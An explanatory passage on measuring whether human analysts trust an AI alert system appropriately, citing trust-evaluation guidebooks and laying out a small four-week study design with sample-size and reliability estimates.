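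Some of the guidebook's other recommendations are easier to carry out because the answers can be right or wrong. It recommends finding out whether users know the system's limitations and can predict what it will do. In the alert example, evaluators could ask operators which kinds of alert the AI gets wrong, then have them predict its answers on new ones. The guidebook also recommends assessing training on representative troops rather than on engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. A hand-picked crew might understand the system much better than its eventual users.

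According to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), Mellinger, Brooks, Fairfax and Justice published the guidebook of the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in April 2025. It gives recommendations for developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning, and emphasises both the system's trustworthiness and operators' trust in it.

In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Executive Summary*, Neubauer, Baker and colleagues (2022) point out that questionnaires capture trust only at separate moments. They recommend measuring it before, during and after teamwork. Their software for the Army combines about 40 questionnaires with records of how team members communicate. It displays high trust in green and low trust in red, which could encourage a commander to treat more trust as better. Neubauer and colleagues acknowledge that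 green may have to mean appropriate trust instead, and red too much or too little.

### A plan for a small study

Suppose a company wants to know whether 20 analysts trust its alert AI appropriately. Twenty people are too few for a factor analysis or an item-response model, so the study should rely mainly on questions with a right answer. A four-week plan could look like this:

| What to measure | When | What to compare it with |
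|---|---|---|
| How many of the next 20 routine and next 20 unusual alerts the AI will get right | Before training, after training, after week 1 and after week 4 | The AI's accuracy on each kind of alert |
| How many of the same alerts the analyst would get right alone | The same four occasions | The analysts' first answers |
| McGrath and colleagues' three trust items, plus one on the maker's intentions | The same four occasions | The same analyst's earlier ratings |
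| First answer, AI's answer and final answer | 100 randomly chosen alerts per analyst | The correct answers |
| Whether the analyst opened the evidence, and how many alerts arrived that hour | Every alert | Busy hours against quiet ones |

Each questionnaire has eight questions, few enough to answer during a shift. The company should report the predictions for each kind of alert separately and exclude the question about the maker's intentions from the trust average. It should also withhold individual answers from managers, so that analysts have less reason to give the answers they think are expected.

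With 20 analysts, the study can detect only fairly large changes. If changes in the analysts' predictions have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the company has an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about 8 points between two occasions. It would probably miss a change of 3 points.

Analysts should give a first answer on only some alerts, because doing so on every alert would change how they work. If they resemble the operator in the alert example, each will initially be right when the AI is wrong on about ten of their 100 sampled alerts. An analyst who keeps the right answer on four of those ten could have a true rate of doing so anywhere from 0.12 to 0.74, so the company shouldn't use this rate to rank individuals. The 20 analysts together provide about 200 such cases, which is enough for a useful group estimate.

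The reliability figure should come from the same four weeks and the same kinds of alert, not from the vendor's marketing material. To estimate the AI's accuracy on unusual alerts to within about 5 percentage points, investigators need to determine whether around 400 of them were real. They should choose these at random and include alerts that both the AI and the analyst dismissed. Otherwise they will miss real problems that both overlooked, and the AI will look more reliable than it is. If the vendor updates the AI during the study, each version needs its own figure.

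The AI makes few mistakes on routine alerts, so the company could also plant wrong labels and count how many the analysts catch. It should plant them sparingly and correct them before anyone acts on them. One planted error per 100 routine alerts raises the error rate from 5% to about 6%, but ten would roughly triple it and give analysts good reason to trust the AI less.

Suppose that after four weeks the analysts predict the AI will get 16 of the next 20 unusual alerts right, or 80%, when its measured accuracy is 57.5%. If they also accept most of its wrong labels on those alerts, the company should show them the AI's record on each kind of alert. But if they predict 12 out of 20, which is about right, and accept wrong labels mainly in the busiest hours, they already know the AI's weakness. They probably need fewer alerts per hour, and training them to trust the AI less is unlikely to help.
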